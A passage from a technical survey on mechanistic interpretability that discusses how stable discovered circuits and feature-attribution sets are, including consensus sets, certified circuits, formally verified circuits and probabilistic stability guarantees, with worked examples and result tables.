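The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* each came from 1,050 prompts, so their transfer does not show that sets found on single prompts would also transfer. Franco and colleagues found separate groups of single-prompt circuits for the two name orders but did not swap circuits between the groups. GPT-2 small is small enough for that experiment, which would show whether the two groups are different ways of finding the name or different selections from the same mechanism.

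## Consensus sets and stability guarantees

When a search returns a different set for each sample of prompts, a researcher can keep only the members that recur. Alternatively, the researcher can prove that changes to the data within stated limits cannot change the set.

### Counting how often each component recurs

Stability selection, a statistical method from 2010, repeats a selection on many subsamples of the data and keeps whatever is selected often enough. Parekh's consensus circuits use the same kind of count, but across pruning settings instead of subsamples.

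In an invented example, a researcher resamples a set of prompts ten times and looks for an irreducible set of components at θ = 0.8 each time. Every run returns A, B and one of R, S and T, which carry the same information. R appears in four runs, and S and T in three each. Two runs also include U and one includes V, because the other members fall just short of the threshold on those samples.

| Runs a component must appear in | Members | Share recovered on all prompts |
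|---|---|---|
| All ten (the intersection) | A, B | 0.45 |
| At least five | A, B | 0.45 |
| At least four | A, B, R | 0.84 |
| At least three | A, B, R, S, T | 0.86 |
| At least one (the union) | All seven | 0.90 |

The intersection is the most stable of these sets, but it is far from sufficient. The union is sufficient but not minimal, because A, B and R are enough without its other four members. Requiring each member to appear in at least half of the runs doesn't help here, because R, S and T each appear in fewer than half. A majority rule did help in the copying experiment on Pythia-1.4B, where it restored nearly all the accuracy that the strict intersection lost.

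A cut-off of four runs gives a sufficient set here, but R is in it by luck. If the search is equally likely to return R, S or T, another ten runs could easily return S most often.

A consensus set therefore needs its own sufficiency test, preferably on prompts not used to select it. If the share recovered is below θ, the researcher can add components in order of frequency until the set reaches θ, then try deleting each member again. In the example, this gives A, B and R. To report the result fairly, the researcher would state that A and B recur and that any one of R, S or T completes the set.

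The increase in size can be much larger in real graphs. In one of Parekh's analyses, the 625 edges common to three pruned graphs had 78% of the total edge weight, and reaching 96% took 36,350 edges. Both percentages are shares of the scores, so neither set has been shown to be sufficient.

### Certified circuits

A count of past runs does not guarantee anything about the next dataset. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) derives a guarantee from a similar count. Its method works with any search that takes a set of examples and returns a set of components.

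1. Start with examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles or 100 indirect-object prompts.
2. Delete each example with a fixed probability and run the search on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
3. Count how many of the resulting circuits include each component.
4. Certify a component as "in" if a statistical test shows that its true frequency is above a cut-off, which is 0.95 for images. Certify it as "out" if the search omits it that consistently.
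5. Abstain on every other component, and leave it out of the circuit.

The guarantee works because each example is missing from many of the subsamples. For images the deletion probability is 0.6, so replacing one photograph leaves 60% of the subsamples and their circuits unchanged. A component that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits could disappear from the other 40% and still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the subsamples omit both photographs, so a majority is no longer certain.

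The same argument covers added and removed examples. For a deletion probability p and a cut-off c, the guarantee covers r edits as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − c. It therefore covers one edit to the set of 50 photographs. For the prompts, Anani and colleagues used deletion probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, so the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts.

They claim that the certified circuit stays the same after these edits, but their proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. If a component's frequency falls from 0.96 to 0.56, it still has a majority, but a new run with the 0.95 cut-off would abstain on it and leave it out of the circuit.

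Another problem is that the largest guarantees for prompts, those for 42 or more edits, depend on how the software handles empty subsamples. At a deletion probability of 0.99, a subsample drawn from 100 prompts contains one prompt on average, and 37% of subsamples contain none. If the search returned nothing for an empty subsample, no component could have a frequency above 0.63, which is below the lowest cut-off of 0.85. At a deletion probability of 0.95, fewer than 1% of subsamples are empty, so the problem hardly arises.

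The table compares certified circuits with those from a single ordinary search, each at the size where it was most accurate. Size is the share of channels kept in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the share of edges kept in GPT-2 small.

| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's size | Certified circuit's accuracy | Certified circuit's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
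| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object with distractions added | 98% | 99% | 80% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1% |

The GPT-2 results suggest that many edges with unstable membership are also unnecessary. But 13% of the edges is still about 4,200, and certification doesn't test whether a circuit is irreducible. If two interchangeable edges both appear in nearly every subsample's circuit, the method certifies both.

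The image results are harder to interpret. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits gave the right label 94% of the time and the full model only 7%. The circuits' labels must differ from the full model's on at least 87% of these images, so the circuits are poor explanations of the model's behavior on them.

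Anani and colleagues also tested a majority rule, which keeps every component found in more than half of the same subsamples. On images, this rule produced more accurate circuits than the ordinary search, but the certified circuits were more accurate still. By this measure, the strict cut-off did no harm, unlike in the seven-component example. The gain also depended on the network, and in a vision transformer the accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

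The method takes little compute when the search scores each example separately, because the software can reuse the scores in every subsample. Certifying a ResNet-101 circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a single search. The main drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. With 50 photographs, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers required a guarantee against more than about three edits, but with 1,000 photographs, circuits certified against 59 edits still outperformed ordinary ones.

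In 40 repetitions with different random deletions, the image circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.97. This is well above the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest, but their minimum applies to resampled data, and these repetitions all used the same photographs.

### Circuits verified over a region of inputs

A circuit that stays the same when the dataset changes can still fail on a new input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. For each of several images, they define a region containing every image whose pixels differ from the original's by at most a small amount. A verifier must then prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full model's throughout the region.

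Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so the researchers joined the full network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. The search then deleted components one at a time, like the verified search for input features. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sample images instead of a proof.

| Dataset | Size, checked on samples | Faithful throughout the region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
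|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sizes are in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the others. Most of the circuits that passed on the samples failed somewhere in the region, although the region contains only slight changes. The verified circuits all held, with only about one to three more members on average, but they took minutes to find, while the searches that used samples took less than a second.

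Hadad and colleagues also let the replacement values vary over every value the removed components can produce on inputs in a region. Circuits found with zeros or averages as replacement values passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases. Proving a circuit faithful in this way avoids a weakness of nearly all the sufficiency tests described so far, whose results depend on one particular replacement value.

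Adding a component to a faithful circuit cannot make it unfaithful if three conditions hold: the proof covers both the inputs and the replacement values, the replacement region contains the input region, and the replacement region also allows any mixture of the activations it allows. One pass of deletions then gives a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit.

The researchers can sometimes show that no smaller faithful circuit exists in the network. If removing a group of components from the full network makes it unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. If three such groups have no members in common, the smallest faithful circuit has at least three components. In some runs, the deletion search found a circuit whose size equaled this kind of lower bound, so no faithful circuit could be smaller.

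These experiments all used small image networks, since the limits on verifiers apply here too.

### Revealing more of the input

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call a set of input features, such as tokens or image patches, stable if the model's decision stays the same whatever other features are revealed. A stable set is therefore super-sufficient for decisions. One of their examples shows an unstable set. A vision transformer labels a picture "goldfish" when it sees only the quarter of the patches with the highest attribution scores, but "axolotl" when it sees one more patch.

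Checking every addition takes too many runs, so Xue and colleagues limit the number of added features and change the model to make a proof possible. The new model averages the original's outputs over many copies of the input, each of which keeps a feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise. As in *Certified Circuits*, any one feature is missing from most copies when λ is small, so revealing it can change the probability of each class by at most λ.

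Suppose the new model gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.80 and the next class 0.10. Each revealed feature can close the gap of 0.70 by at most 2λ. With λ = 1/4, adding one feature cannot change the decision, because 0.70/0.50 = 1.4. With λ = 1/8, adding two features cannot change it, but the new model then receives only an eighth of the features at a time and is less accurate. The guarantee also applies only to this averaged model, not the original.

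In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) seek a weaker guarantee that doesn't require changing the model. They reveal up to r further features at random and estimate how often the decision stays the same. About 740 runs are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features the input has.

A high stability rate can hide a predictable failure. Suppose a set leaves ten tokens of a review hidden, and the decision changes only when "not" is revealed. If the experimenter reveals at most one token, there are 11 equally likely cases, including revealing none. The stability rate is therefore 10/11, or 91%, even though revealing "not" always changes the decision.

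Jin and colleagues tested the stability of sets containing the top quarter of features, as ranked by several attribution methods. On images, all the methods gave more stable sets than random selection, and LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) did best. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa on tweets, where each token was a feature.

### Whether a guarantee covers a paraphrase

| Guarantee | What may change | What stays the same |
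|---|---|---|
| *Certified Circuits* | A limited number of examples in the dataset | The majority vote on each certified component |
| Hadad and colleagues | The input, within a small region | The circuit's output, to within a set distance of the full model's |
| Xue and colleagues | How many other features of the same input are visible, up to a limit | The averaged model's decision |
| Jin and colleagues | The same, with features revealed at random | The original model's decision, at an estimated rate |

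Only *Certified Circuits* covers paraphrasing, because it allows a prompt to be replaced with any other. If the guarantee covers nine edits, a researcher can reword nine of the 100 prompts without changing the majority votes, but rewording all 100 could change them. The guarantee also does not show that the circuit restores the model's answer on the reworded prompts.

A typical paraphrase would fall outside the region that Hadad and colleagues use, because replacing a word usually moves its embedding a long way and adding one shifts every later token. The guarantees about revealed features don't apply either, because they cover only masked versions of the same prompt, and a paraphrase contains new tokens.

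A proof that a set of tokens is sufficient in the strict sense studied by Bassan and colleagues would come closer to a stability guarantee. The proof would apply to every prompt of the same length that has those tokens in the same positions, but most rewordings move the tokens.

A statistical guarantee is more practical. The researcher can generate paraphrases at random by a fixed procedure, run the same set on each and record the share recovered. If the set succeeded on all 299 of 299 paraphrases, the formula that Jin and colleagues use when every sampled decision stays the same would give 95% confidence that the set fails on at most 1% of such paraphrases. The result would hold only for paraphrases generated by that procedure. If the procedure never changed the order of the names, for example, the set could still fail on every prompt with a different order.
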